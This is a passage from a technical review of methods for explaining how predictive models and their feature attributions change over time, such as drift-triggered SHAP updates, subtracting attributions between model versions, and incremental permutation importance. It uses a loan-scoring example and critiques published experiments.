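Haug and colleagues tested CDLEEDS on four datasets. For each, they explained 100 randomly chosen observations at the start of the stream and then recomputed an explanation only when CDLEEDS triggered an update. They compared the results with the true SHAP values at every time step.

| Dataset | Recalculations avoided | Average deviation from true SHAP values |
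|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bank-Marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ (IQ test) | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity | 56% | 0.11 |

The savings also varied within a dataset. For Adult, they ranged from 62% for the observation that needed the most recalculations to 93% for the one that needed the fewest.

Haug and colleagues call the deviations negligible because individual attributions reached 17.5 on Adult and −24 on Electricity. Those are the extremes, so comparing the deviations with typical attributions would be more informative. Values this large cannot be attributions of a probability, so they are presumably in log-odds, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. The error on the IQ data may therefore matter, because a difference of 0.45 in log-odds can change a probability by as much as 11 percentage points.

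The percentages are also measured against recomputing every explanation at every time step. A lender that recomputed at every 25th step would also avoid 96% of recalculations. Haug and colleagues did not test such a schedule, so their results do not show how much of the saving comes from detecting change. CDLEEDS should have an advantage over such a schedule when changes are sudden and affect only some applicants. In their plots, alerts became more frequent after known drifts and often came from only some neighbourhoods.

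Another gap is that the experiment used logistic regression, chosen because its SHAP values are quick to compute, so the true values could be obtained for comparison. A lender with a logistic regression has little need for CDLEEDS. The method would be most useful for complex models with strong interactions, where attributions can move between features while their total stays the same, but the experiment does not cover that case.

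### How well it detected drift

CDLEEDS can also check for drift in the whole stream by combining the tests from all its leaves. Haug and colleagues compared it with six other detectors on 11 datasets. Five of the six monitor the model's error rate, so they need true outcomes, and the sixth, ERICS, monitors the model's parameters. CDLEEDS needs only the model's predictions, so it cannot detect real drift if the model stays fixed.

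The main measure averaged the share of known drifts that a detector found and the share of its alarms that were correct. CDLEEDS had the highest mean score, 0.58, but the next three detectors scored 0.56, 0.56 and 0.55. When Haug and colleagues ranked the detectors on each dataset, one called ADWIN had the best average rank and CDLEEDS came second. CDLEEDS came fourth of seven on speed. Its delay before first detecting a drift ranged from 152 observations on data about flying insects to more than 13,000 on a synthetic stream with gradual drift.

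A score of 0.58 is also modest, because a detector that raised an alarm at every step would find every drift and so score at least 0.5, however many of its alarms were false. CDLEEDS was competitive with the detectors of 2022, but none of them was reliable across these datasets. Most of the real-world streams contained artificial drift, created by shuffling the values of the most informative features. Only the IQ and insect data contained drift that arose during data collection.

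False alarms matter less for updating explanations than for retraining, since they only lead to an unnecessary recalculation. A missed change leaves an outdated explanation on file. A lender could therefore choose a more sensitive setting for updating explanations than for deciding when to retrain.

### Old explanations of retrained fraud detectors

An outdated explanation may still be roughly right. Ozechi measured how much of an explanation's value remains after the model is retrained, using the card transactions in which he had found virtual drift but no sign of real drift.

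The models were isolation forests, which detect anomalies without fraud labels. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to transactions that only a few splits separate from the rest. Ozechi trained one forest on the first 354,324 transactions (60% of the data), kept it fixed, and compared it with forests retrained for each of the four later windows.

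He explained the forests with ExIFFI, a method specific to isolation forests, and did not test LIME or SHAP. ExIFFI follows a transaction down each tree and, at every split, gives the feature used there a credit. The credit is the number of training transactions that reached the split divided by the number that went the same way as this one. If a split sends 5 of 100 transactions to one side, its feature gets a credit of 20 for a transaction on that side and about 1.05 for one on the other. ExIFFI adds up each feature's credits over all the trees. The resulting importances have no base value, so the argument from local accuracy does not apply to them.

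Ozechi tested an explanation by replacing the values of its five most important features with their medians from the training period and measuring the relative change in the anomaly score. If those features drive the score, replacing them should change it more than replacing five random features. He ran this test on the retrained forests, once with their own explanations and once with those of the original forest.

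| Window | New explanation | Old explanation | Random features | Old as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0019 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0019 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.0019 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0021 | 72% |

The features picked out by the old explanations still mattered to the retrained forests. They had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features, but only about three-quarters of the effect of features picked out by new explanations. This gap did not widen from the first window to the last. Ozechi concludes that the loss from using an old explanation is fixed, at least over these four windows. He recommends regenerating explanations after every update when they have to describe current decisions accurately, and using old ones only as a secondary diagnostic until the new ones are ready.

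The cause of the gap is less certain. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so even two forests trained on the same data would differ somewhat in their explanations. Ozechi does not report comparing two such forests. Some of the gap may therefore come from retraining rather than drift, which would also help explain why it did not grow.

The paper also gives two different descriptions of how the forests were retrained. In the methods section, each forest is trained only on its own window, but in the results it is trained on all the data up to that window. In the second case, the original training data would make up 86% of the data for the first retrained forest and 60% for the last. This overlap would help old explanations stay relevant, so a lender that discards its older data might see a larger loss.

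All the effects are small in absolute terms. Even a new explanation's top five features, out of 376, changed the score by only about 4%, because these forests spread their scores over many features. The original forest was also a weak fraud detector. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. The share that survives retraining could be very different for a supervised credit model that relies on a few strong features. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) reports that researchers have used SHAP with isolation forests, so someone could repeat Ozechi's test with SHAP on the same data.

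## Comparing two model versions by subtracting their explanations

A lender that has explained the same applicant's score under versions A and B can subtract A's explanation from B's, feature by feature. With (0,0) as background, the applicant with a steady income and low debt has SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.1 under version A and 0.3 and 0.3 under version B. The differences are −0.2 for steady income and +0.2 for low debt. For SHAP, these differences are exactly the SHAP values of the change in the score.

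### Subtracting SHAP values

Write D for the change in the score from version A to version B:

D(x1, x2) = f_B(x1, x2) − f_A(x1, x2) = −0.4·x1 + 0.4·x1·x2

D is −0.4 for applicants with a steady income and high debt, and zero for everyone else.

Lundberg and Lee's formula for the attributions is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and the weights depend only on how many features are present. The marginal value function v(S) is an average of the model's scores. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so v_B(S) − v_A(S) = v_D(S) for every set S. Putting both versions through the same weighted sum gives

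φ_i(f_B, x) − φ_i(f_A, x) = φ_i(f_B − f_A, x)

for every feature i. This is the linearity of SHAP across versions. It holds when both explanations use the same input, background and value function.

Applying Shapley's rule to D confirms the result for the applicant (1,1). If income is added first, D falls from 0 to −0.4, and adding low debt returns it to 0. If debt is added first, D stays at 0. Averaging the two orders gives −0.2 for income and +0.2 for debt. The update penalised people with a steady income and high debt, so the attribution for steady income falls, and the attribution for low debt rises because low debt avoids the penalty.

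The same argument works for conditional SHAP values if both versions use the same conditional distribution. It fails for path-dependent Tree SHAP, because two versions that give everyone the same score can have different trees and training counts. Subtracting their attributions could show a change even though no score changed. Both explanations must also be on the same scale. A difference between attributions in log-odds explains a change in log-odds, which can correspond to a large or small change in probability.

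Two versions can give different scores even when the difference between their attributions is zero. In the earlier example, an update to version A raises the scores of (1,1) and (0,0) by 0.1 and lowers the other two by 0.1. Every score changes, but the applicant (1,1) still has SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.1. Comparing explanations for other applicants would reveal the update, because the attribution of steady income for (1,0) falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

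Losing her income would lower this applicant's score by as much as before, even though the attribution of income fell by 0.2. The only change for her is that taking on more debt now lowers her score more than it did. The attribution of income fell because the comparison between her and the reference applicant goes through a kind of applicant whose score fell.

### When LIME has the same property

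LIME's surrogate is a weighted least-squares fit. Without feature selection, its coefficients are

w = (ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ · ZᵀΠy

where Z lists the masks, with a column of ones for the intercept, Π holds their weights, and y lists the model's scores. Only y depends on the model. If the lender explains both versions with the same altered inputs and weights, subtracting the coefficients is equivalent to fitting one surrogate to the change in the scores. The software's default fit adds a small penalty on large coefficients, known as ridge regression. This keeps the property, because the coefficients are still a fixed matrix times y.

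Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with a very large number of samples, tabular LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. When they ran LIME repeatedly on two smooth functions and on their sum, the average explanations added up as predicted, apart from sampling noise.

Feature selection breaks the property because the lasso may keep different features for different versions. Suppose LIME weights all four masks equally and can keep only one feature. For version A it keeps income, with a coefficient of 0.5. For version B income and debt tie, and if LIME keeps debt, the coefficient is 0.3. Subtracting A's coefficients from B's then gives −0.5 for income and +0.3 for debt, whereas the surrogate for D has −0.2 and +0.2. Kernel SHAP can have the same problem because the SHAP library's default selection step can set some attributions to zero. Patel turned this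 step off in his experiments.

LIME's differences also depend on the neighbourhood. With equal weights they match the SHAP differences, but if each removed feature halves a mask's weight, they become −0.133 and +0.267. As the neighbourhood narrows, they approach 0 and +0.4, the changes in how much the applicant would lose by giving up each feature. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would therefore describe her situation better than SHAP does, if the lender can take enough samples to estimate the differences.

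### Reusing old attributions

Rearranging the linearity equation gives φ_i(f_B, x) = φ_i(f_A, x) + φ_i(D, x). A lender with the old attributions on file could therefore compute attributions only for the difference D and add them to the old ones. This suggests two ways to save computation. Both are derived from linearity, and no experiment on successive model versions supports either.

The simpler case is a boosted tree model, whose score is the sum of the outputs of many trees. Suppose the lender keeps its 1,000 trees of depth six and trains 50 more on recent repayments. D is then the sum of the new trees' outputs. Tree SHAP takes about 2.3 million basic steps to explain the original model and about 115,000 to explain the added trees, and the new attributions are exact.

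This works only if the old trees and the background data stay the same. For a classifier, the attributions must also be in log-odds, because boosted trees' outputs usually add up on that scale. A random forest averages its trees, so the lender would have to multiply the old attributions by 1,000/1,050 before adding the new trees' share. If the lender retrains from scratch, it has no old trees to reuse.

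The other saving applies when an update changes most scores only slightly and the lender estimates SHAP values by sampling masks. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), Witter, Liu and Musco use a related idea to explain a single model. They fit a simpler model to some of the original model's outputs, calculate the simpler model's Shapley values exactly, and use sampling only for the difference between the two models. The variance of the estimate then depends on the square of that difference. The simpler model can be any model whose Shapley values are quick to compute, including a weighted sum of decision trees.

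Version A could take the place of the simpler model:

φ_i(f_B, x) ≈ φ_i(f_A, x) + average over sampled S of c_i(S) · [v_B(S) − v_A(S)]

The factor c_i(S) depends on the mask and on how the lender samples masks, but not on either version. In the simplest estimator, the variance grows with the square of the outputs. If the two versions' outputs differ by a tenth of version B's output for every mask, estimating the change takes about a hundredth as many masks as estimating B's explanation to the same accuracy. Each mask requires querying both versions unless the lender saved A's outputs, so the number of queries falls by about a factor of fifty.

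Kernel SHAP would usually save less. As Witter and colleagues point out, it already gives exact values for a function that is linear in the mask once it has sampled enough different masks. The saving therefore depends on the part of the change that is not linear. In the loan example, version A is linear, so D contains all of version B's interaction and would be no easier to explain than B.

In their tests on eight datasets, a good approximation made the error of the estimates up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. But when they used trees as the simpler model, they needed a fairly large sample to beat Kernel SHAP, because the trees first had to be fitted to the model's behaviour. A previous version needs no such training, but its own attributions must be accurate, because any error in them carries over. Each further update adds another sampling error, so a lender that updated its files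 this way would have to recompute them fully from time to time.

### When the background changes too

A lender that retrains its model will often update the background data at the same time. Suppose the lender changes the background data from (0,0) to the sample of recent applicants used earlier, half of whom have a steady income and none of whom have low debt. The table gives the attributions for applicant (1,1), with income first and debt second.

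| | Old background | New background |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.10 |
| Version B | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.40 |

If the lender subtracts the explanation on file (version A, old background) from the new one (version B, new background), it gets −0.35 for income and +0.30 for debt. The income figure greatly overstates the update's effect, because part of it comes from the new background.

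How much of the change is attributed to the model depends on whether the model or the background changes first. If the model changes first, its share is (−0.20, +0.20) and the background's is (−0.15, +0.10). If the background changes first, the model's share is (−0.10, +0.30) and the background's is (−0.25, 0). The total is (−0.35, +0.30) in both cases.

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, face a similar choice of order in explaining why one person's score changed when both her features and the model changed. They say existing methods cannot explain this because they assume a fixed model. They therefore treat the model as another player in Shapley's rule and average over the orders in which the features and the model could be changed.

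Suppose an applicant with a steady income pays down her debt while the lender replaces version A with version B, and her score rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The repayment would have raised her score by 0.1 under version A and by 0.5 under version B, so its attribution is the average, +0.3. Switching to version B would have lowered her score by 0.4 before the repayment and left it unchanged afterward, so the switch's attribution is −0.2, even though her score rose overall.

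The same averaging can divide a change in attributions between the model and the background. In the table above, the model's share becomes (−0.15, +0.25) and the background's (−0.20, +0.05). Averaging removes the dependence on order by, in effect, choosing a third background, a pool that gives the old and new backgrounds equal weight. Because marginal SHAP values are averages over the background, the lender would get the same share for the model by explaining D against that pool.

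If a lender only wants to know what the update did, explaining both versions with the same background is simpler. The old background makes the result comparable with the explanations on file, while the new one compares the applicant with the people who apply now. Either choice is defensible if the lender records it. The lender must be able to run version A again to use the new background, or to compare the versions for an applicant whose prediction it has not explained before.

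### Separating a change from sampling noise

Patel used repeated runs to rule out sampling noise, and these runs also show how large that noise is. He called the typical difference between two runs with different random seeds the seed-noise floor. For the attribution of age in his income model, the median difference was 0.0003 for Kernel SHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. As a share of each explanation's total attributions, LIME's noise was about five times Kernel SHAP's.

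He then compared these noise floors with the effect of rounding ages into ranges, which changes the function much as a small update would. The ranges had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. The table gives the median change in the attribution of age as a multiple of the noise floor.

| Ranges | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
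| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Kernel SHAP's changes exceeded its floor in all six cases, while LIME's did in only two. With ten ranges of equal width, LIME's change was about a sixteenth of the typical difference between two runs, so someone who ran LIME once on each version with separate seeds could not distinguish the change from variation between runs.

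LIME's attributions may have changed despite the low multiples. Patel used the same random draws for the original and rounded models but different draws to measure the floor, a mismatch he acknowledges. With shared draws and no feature selection, linearity applies, so the only noise left in the difference comes from explaining D. The floor also includes noise from the parts of the model that did not change, so it is too strict a test for a comparison with shared draws.

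A better test is to repeat the subtraction with several seeds, using the same seed for both versions each time, and see how much the differences vary. Running the same model twice with the same seed would not show how much noise to expect, because the difference would always be zero.

One shared draw of masks is not enough. In the earlier example of LIME with only three masks, the attribution differences are −0.4 and +0.4 if LIME draws (1,0) for both versions, but both differences are zero if it draws (0,1) instead. Repeated draws would show how unreliable either result is.

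In a test closer to an ordinary retraining, Patel also trained a second forest on rounded ages and explained both forests' predictions for 60 people. The median change in the attribution of age was about 2% of the total attributions for SHAP (about 23 times its noise floor on the same scale) and 0.7% for LIME (about 1.6 times). The SHAP change was roughly twice as large as when he rounded ages into five ranges without retraining. Both the forest and the ages changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

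Training can also be random, as it is for isolation forests, and using more masks won't remove the differences this causes. To find out whether new data caused a change, the lender would also have to retrain on the old data a few times and see how much the attributions change.

### Auditing 45 pairs of models

In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) tested subtraction on a larger scale. They made 45 comparisons, using five model families, three pairs of settings per family and three standard datasets (breast cancer, wine and handwritten digits). For each comparison, they trained two models on the same data with different settings, such as tree depth.

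They used occlusion instead of SHAP or LIME. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a typical value from the training data and records how far the score falls. It takes one query per feature, but it leaves out most of the masks that SHAP uses, and its attributions don't necessarily add up to the score. For the applicant (1,1), replacing each feature with 0 gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.1 under version A and 0.5 and 0.5 under version B. The differences are 0 and +0.4, the same as for LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood.

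Hemmat and Fatemi calculate a range of measures from the differences. Three are the most important for judging the results:

- The magnitude is the sum of the absolute attribution differences, averaged over the test inputs.
- The Delta Conservation Error (DCE) is the average gap between the total of the attribution differences and the change in the score.
- Behaviour-Attribution Coupling (BAC) is the correlation, across inputs, between the total absolute attribution difference and the absolute change in the score.

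| Model family | Magnitude | DCE | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.2 | 29.6 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.4 | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Hemmat and Fatemi conclude from these averages that random forests change their reliance on features the most. But the scores for different model families are not on the same scale. Random forests and nearest neighbours output only probabilities, which the audit converts to log-odds, adding one billionth to avoid dividing by zero. A probability of exactly 1 then becomes a score of about 20.7, while a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2. In a nearest-neighbour model with ten neighbours, one neighbour with a different label is enough to cause that drop. This probably explains much of the large magnitudes for these two families,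 so the table is a poor guide to which kind of model changes most.

The DCE is also hard to interpret because it can be above zero even for perfect SHAP values. An additive method's attributions sum to the score minus the baseline's score, so the DCE will be above zero if an update changes the baseline's score. Hemmat and Fatemi expect it to be above zero because occlusion is not additive, and they advise switching to an additive method when it is high. But occlusion is additive for logistic regression, whose score is linear, so that model's average DCE of 0.5 must come from changes in the baseline's score. Subtracting those changes from the score difference would correct the measure.

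The strongest results are for BAC, which reached 0.998 when a support vector machine for breast cancer switched from a polynomial to a radial kernel, changing the shape of its possible boundaries. Hemmat and Fatemi take high values to mean that the attribution changes match changes in behaviour, and they suggest treating an update as risky if BAC is below 0.2 and the magnitude is medium or large.

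Correct SHAP differences can also have a low BAC. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the BAC is only 0.58, because the attributions for applicant (1,1) correctly change by as much in total as those for (1,0), even though the score for (1,1) stays the same.

Five of the 45 comparisons had a DCE of exactly zero and the same ten top features in both models. Hemmat and Fatemi describe these updates as "cosmetic" and the results as a check that the method leaves small changes alone. The definitions of the settings in scikit-learn, the software library they used, suggest that the two models in each pair were identical:

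- Three pairs changed how a nearest-neighbour model searches for neighbours, on all three datasets. Both search methods are exact, so they find the same neighbours except perhaps when distances tie.
- One pair changed how a support vector machine for breast cancer sets the width of its kernel. The two rules differ only by the variance of the data, which is 1 because the audit standardises every feature.
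- One pair changed how many features a random forest for wine considers at each split, from the square root of the number of features to its base-2 logarithm. With 13 features, both round down to 3, and the random seed was the same.

For the forest pair, the two rules give 5 and 4 on the cancer data, which has 30 features, and 8 and 6 on the digits data, which has 64. The perfect score appeared only for wine, where the two rules give the same number.

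The five results therefore confirm that the code reports no change when nothing has changed, but they don't measure how sensitive the method is to small updates. The paper also lists the kernel-width pair for wine as an example of a large structural change, with a BAC of 0.956, although the two settings should be almost or exactly the same there too. A correlation ignores scale, so it can be high even when both quantities are tiny.

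### Rules for where two versions disagree

An attribution difference describes one applicant at a time. Someone responsible for the loan model may first want to know which applicants get a different decision. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) proposes DeltaXplainer for this purpose. The method pools the training data of both versions, marks each observation on which the two versions disagree, and trains a decision tree to predict which observations are marked. Each branch that ends in predicted disagreement becomes a rule.

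With a threshold of 0.5, the loan example needs only one rule, that the versions disagree when an applicant has a steady income and high debt. This rule is easier to understand than a list of attribution differences, and it shows the interaction directly. It doesn't show which version approves the loan, but querying each version would.

Rida and colleagues tested the method on retrained random forests, altering the newer part of the data in three ways. The table gives averages over ten runs on an electricity market dataset, with each leaf of the tree required to contain at least 1% of the observations. Precision is the share of predicted disagreements that were real, and recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules predicted.

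| Change in the newer data | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Shuffled feature values | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30 |
| Large fixed shift | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The rules worked well after a large shift, which put the disagreements close together. After small noise, they missed three-quarters of the disagreements. Their accuracy was still 95% because the two forests agreed on nearly everything. Allowing leaves of any size raised recall to only 0.39 and the number of rules to about 62. For shuffled values, removing the size limit produced about 550 rules without improving recall.

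An example with synthetic loan applications produced four rules, each covering between 1% and 2% of the data. All four applied to salaries above about $171,000, combined with conditions on education and age. Two applied only to applicants older than 109, because the experiment created drift by adding a large constant to the ages. The rules correctly identified the region affected by this artificial drift, but the example did not test whether people would find such rules useful.

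DeltaXplainer also ignores any change that leaves the decision the same. If an update lowered an applicant's score from 0.8 to 0.55, no rule would cover her, though she would now be close to refusal. Subtracting SHAP values can reveal some of the changes that DeltaXplainer misses. The rule covers an applicant with a steady income and high debt, whose SHAP values change by −0.4 for income and 0 for debt. It does not cover the applicant with a steady income and low debt, but her changes of −0.2 for income and +0.2 for debt are a sign that the model now treats her debt differently, even though her score and the decision are unchanged.

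## Explaining change in models that learn from data streams

When a lender's model learns from every repayment, most changes between versions will be too small to interest anyone, so the lender has to decide which changes to explain as well as how.

In *Visualization and Concept Drift Detection Using Explanations of Incremental Models*, Demšar, Bosnić and Kononenko (2014) explained the current model at regular intervals and whenever its error rate rose significantly. They used IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. One of their tests used STAGGER, an artificial stream of objects with three possible sizes, colours and shapes. A medium-sized blue circle received completely different explanations at two points in the stream because the rule for a positive label had changed from "green or square" to "medium or large".

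They also tried to detect drift by watching for explanations that differed unusually from earlier ones. This detected drift in STAGGER with delays but failed on a second stream whose rule changed less. They could explain a prediction only at the time the model made it, because the next observation would change the model. They left efficient updates of the explanations to future work.

### Choosing a change worth explaining

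Hammer Lab's *Interpretable machine learning* describes a German research project, funded from 2021 to 2025, on detecting changes in models and explaining them to users. In 2022, a team from Bielefeld University and LMU Munich proposed a general method for doing this. They argued that a user who already understands one version of a model needs to learn only what has changed since. Their method requires deciding how to represent a change, how to measure its size, how to compute it efficiently, and when to explain it.

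The best way to represent a change depends on the model. An update to a decision tree may add or remove one small branch, which a person can read directly, but an update to a neural network replaces one black box with another. The team therefore represented a change by the difference in each feature's importance, which they could calculate for any model.

They measured the size of a change by the expected discrepancy between an earlier reference version f_r and the current version f_t:

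Δ(f_r, f_t) = E[ ‖f_t(X) − f_r(X)‖ ]

Here X is a random input, and the expectation E averages over the inputs the model receives. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the expected discrepancy is the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, versions A and B disagree on a quarter of applicants, so the expected discrepancy is 0.25. If nobody with a steady income and high debt applies, the expected discrepancy is zero.

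Estimating the discrepancy after every observation would take too many queries, so the team used ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, to decide when to estimate it. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, in this case whether each prediction was correct, and raises an alert when the average in the newer part of the window differs significantly from the average in the older part. It requires no extra queries because the model has already made these predictions.

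The complete method works as follows.

1. It stores a reference version of the model, a batch of K observations and the importance of each feature.
2. When ADWIN raises an alert, the method collects the next K observations and ignores further alerts while it does so.
3. It estimates the expected discrepancy between the reference version and the current version from both batches.
4. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, it calculates the current feature importances, shows the user how they differ from the stored ones, and makes the current version the new reference.

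The threshold keeps ADWIN's false alarms from reaching the user, but it can also hide changes that matter. The team used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4. Either would suppress an explanation of the change from version A to version B, even though a quarter of the lender's applicants would get a different decision. An update that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged may not trigger a check at all.

### Permutation feature importance

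The team measured importance with permutation feature importance (PFI). To find a feature's PFI, the user shuffles its values among the observations, leaves the other features unchanged, and records how much the model's average error rises. Shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the outcome, so the error should rise a lot if the model relies on the feature.

Suppose again that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and that each version's approve-or-refuse decision is always right at the time. Shuffling changes an applicant's income status half the time. Under version A, this change always reverses the decision, so income has a PFI of 0.5 and debt has a PFI of zero. Under version B, income affects the decision only for applicants with low debt, and debt affects it only for applicants with a steady income, so both have a PFI of 0.25. The update lowers income's PFI by 0.25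 and raises debt's by the same amount.

PFI compares predictions with true outcomes, as ADWIN does here, so a lender that waits years to learn who repays would also wait years for the explanation. The method also doesn't isolate the effect of the update. It measures the old importances on the old batch and the new importances on the new batch, so the differences mix changes in the model with changes in the data. Subtracting SHAP values causes the same problem if the background changes between versions.

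### The STAGGER experiment

The team tested the method on STAGGER with a stream of 2,000 observations. The rule for a positive label changed from "small and red" to "medium or large" around observation 1,250. They trained three incremental classifiers: a random forest, a nearest-neighbour model and a perceptron (a simple linear model). They stored the reference version after 300 observations, collected 300 more after an alert, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each classifier.

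Three sizes, three colours and three shapes give 27 kinds of object. The first rule makes three of them positive, the second makes 18 positive, and no object is positive under both. Two classifiers that had each learned one of the rules perfectly would therefore disagree on 21 of the 27, a discrepancy of about 0.778, and the measured average was 0.779. ADWIN reliably detected the drift, and the discrepancy threshold of 0.3 filtered out its false alarms.

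For perfect classifiers, the importances can also be calculated from the rules. Shuffling sizes changes whether an object is small with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Under the first rule, this affects the classification only if the object is red, as a third of objects are.

| Feature | PFI, "small and red" | PFI, "medium or large" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.148 | 0.444 | +0.296 |
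| Colour | 0.148 | 0 | −0.148 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour example shows the same pattern. Size and colour had small, equal importances before the drift, and only size mattered afterwards.

PFI shows that size became more important but not that its effect reversed. At first only small objects could be positive, and afterwards no small object was. A local explanation would show this reversal. With all 27 kinds of object as the background, the SHAP value of size for a small red object falls from +0.44 to −0.67.

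### Artificial loan applications

A harder test used a stream of 20,000 artificial loan applications, each with nine features, from the Agrawal generator. Approval depended on age and salary at first, and on age and education level from around application 13,333. The team trained the nearest-neighbour model and the random forest 50 times each. ADWIN reliably detected the drift, but the models were much less accurate than on STAGGER, and ADWIN raised more false alarms. The discrepancy threshold of 0.4 filtered these out.

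In the example explanation, the random forest relied on salary and age before the drift, and education became more important than salary afterwards. Before the drift, the forest also relied on commission, which neither rule uses. The generator sets commission to zero for salaries on one side of 75,000 and to between 10,000 and 75,000 for salaries on the other, though the researchers' papers differ on which side is which. Either way, commission shows which side of 75,000 the salary is on, so the forest had learned to use it as a partial substitute for salary. It stopped relying on commission once salary no longer mattered.

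The substitution also makes salary look less important than it is. When the user shuffles salaries, the commissions stay in place and still carry some of the same information, so the error rises less. PFI cannot reveal this because it removes one feature at a time. The team suggested methods based on Shapley values as a possible remedy, because these methods consider features in many combinations.

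Age also gained importance, although it plays the same role in both rules. The team attributed this partly to imperfect training, but noted that a feature's PFI can also change when the rest of a rule changes. They advise interpreting PFI cautiously unless the model is accurate.

They list several limitations. All the data were artificial. The method cannot update the discrepancy one observation at a time, so every explanation must wait for another batch, and the method misses any further change in the meantime. They chose the settings for each experiment and had no general advice on choosing them. A long list of importances may also overwhelm people.

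No users took part in the experiments, so nobody has tested the premise that people find a difference easier to follow than two full explanations. This is a common gap. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, which found that only 5% focused explicitly on evaluating the methods in depth.

### Updating importance with every observation

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, replace occasional snapshots with a running estimate. When a new observation and its outcome arrive, iPFI scores the observation with the current model. It then replaces the value of feature j with a value from an earlier observation and scores it again. The rise in error, λ_t, is one noisy measurement of the feature's importance. iPFI combines it with the previous estimate:

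φ_t = (1 − α) · φ_{t−1} + α · λ_t

The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the new measurement gets. With 20 features, one update takes 21 model evaluations, one for the original observation and one for each altered copy. In their experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues average ten such estimates to reduce noise, which takes about 200 evaluations.

iPFI also needs a supply of earlier values. Uniform sampling gives every past observation the same chance of being chosen. Geometric sampling keeps a fixed number of observations and replaces a random one whenever a new one arrives. If it keeps 100, any given observation has an even chance of being gone after 69 more arrivals, so the store consists mostly of recent data.

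The choice between uniform and geometric sampling matters when the inputs drift. Fumagalli and colleagues swapped the most important feature of an electricity price stream with a random one partway through. Uniform sampling kept drawing replacement values from before the swap, which no longer resembled the current data, and its estimates were wrong. The estimates from geometric sampling matched the importances they calculated from recent batches. They recommend geometric sampling for streams that may drift, and uniform sampling for large datasets whose features don't drift.

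### Reacting quickly or estimating steadily

A large α lets the estimate follow a change quickly but also lets each noisy measurement move it further. If a feature's true importance changes suddenly and the model adapts at once, (1 − α)^k of the gap between the old and new importance remains after k more observations. If the measurements are independent, the variance of the estimate is α/(2 − α) times the variance of one measurement.

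The table applies these formulas to the importance of size in STAGGER after the drift. Fumagalli and colleagues found α between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments, and convert α to a comparable window of N observations using α = 2/(N + 1).

| α | Comparable window | Observations to close half the gap | Observations to close 90% | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
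| 0.01 | 199 | 69 | 230 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 693 | 2,302 | 0.011 |

With the larger α, the estimate adapts ten times faster but is about three times as noisy. The STAGGER stream had only 750 observations after the drift, so with α = 0.001 the estimate would have been little more than halfway to its new value when the stream ended. The best setting depends on the stream, and a lender whose applicants change slowly can use a smaller α than one that expects sudden shocks.

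Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a fixed model and independent observations, the error from the starting value is multiplied by 1 − α with each observation. The remaining variance depends on α and, for geometric sampling, on the size of the store. These results are for the average over all possible choices of earlier values, which a single run only approximates.

For a changing model, the bound on the bias also includes the largest expected discrepancy between the current version and any earlier one, plus the same quantity calculated with the feature's values replaced. The bound is useful when a model settles gradually, but it would not be after the STAGGER drift, because the discrepancy of 0.778 alone exceeds every importance in the table of PFI values. The bound also stays that high long after the estimate has recovered, because it treats every earlier version equally.

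Fumagalli and colleagues compared iPFI with ordinary PFI calculated from all the data, using fixed models on five datasets. They rescaled the importances to lie between 0 and 1 and added up the gaps between the two methods across all features. The median total ranged from 0.010 for the Agrawal data to 0.132 for a bank marketing dataset.

They then trained random forests incrementally on two Agrawal streams, each with a sudden change after 10,000 observations. In one stream they changed the approval rule, and in the other they swapped two important features with two unimportant ones. iPFI reacted quickly to both changes and stayed close to the batch calculations, which were made only at fixed intervals. It still gave commission importance, because it estimates the same quantity as PFI and has the same weakness.

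### Dividing the model's accuracy among features

*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) addresses this weakness with a running version of SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to a model's average loss. SAGE divides among the features the model's total reduction in loss compared with always predicting its average output.

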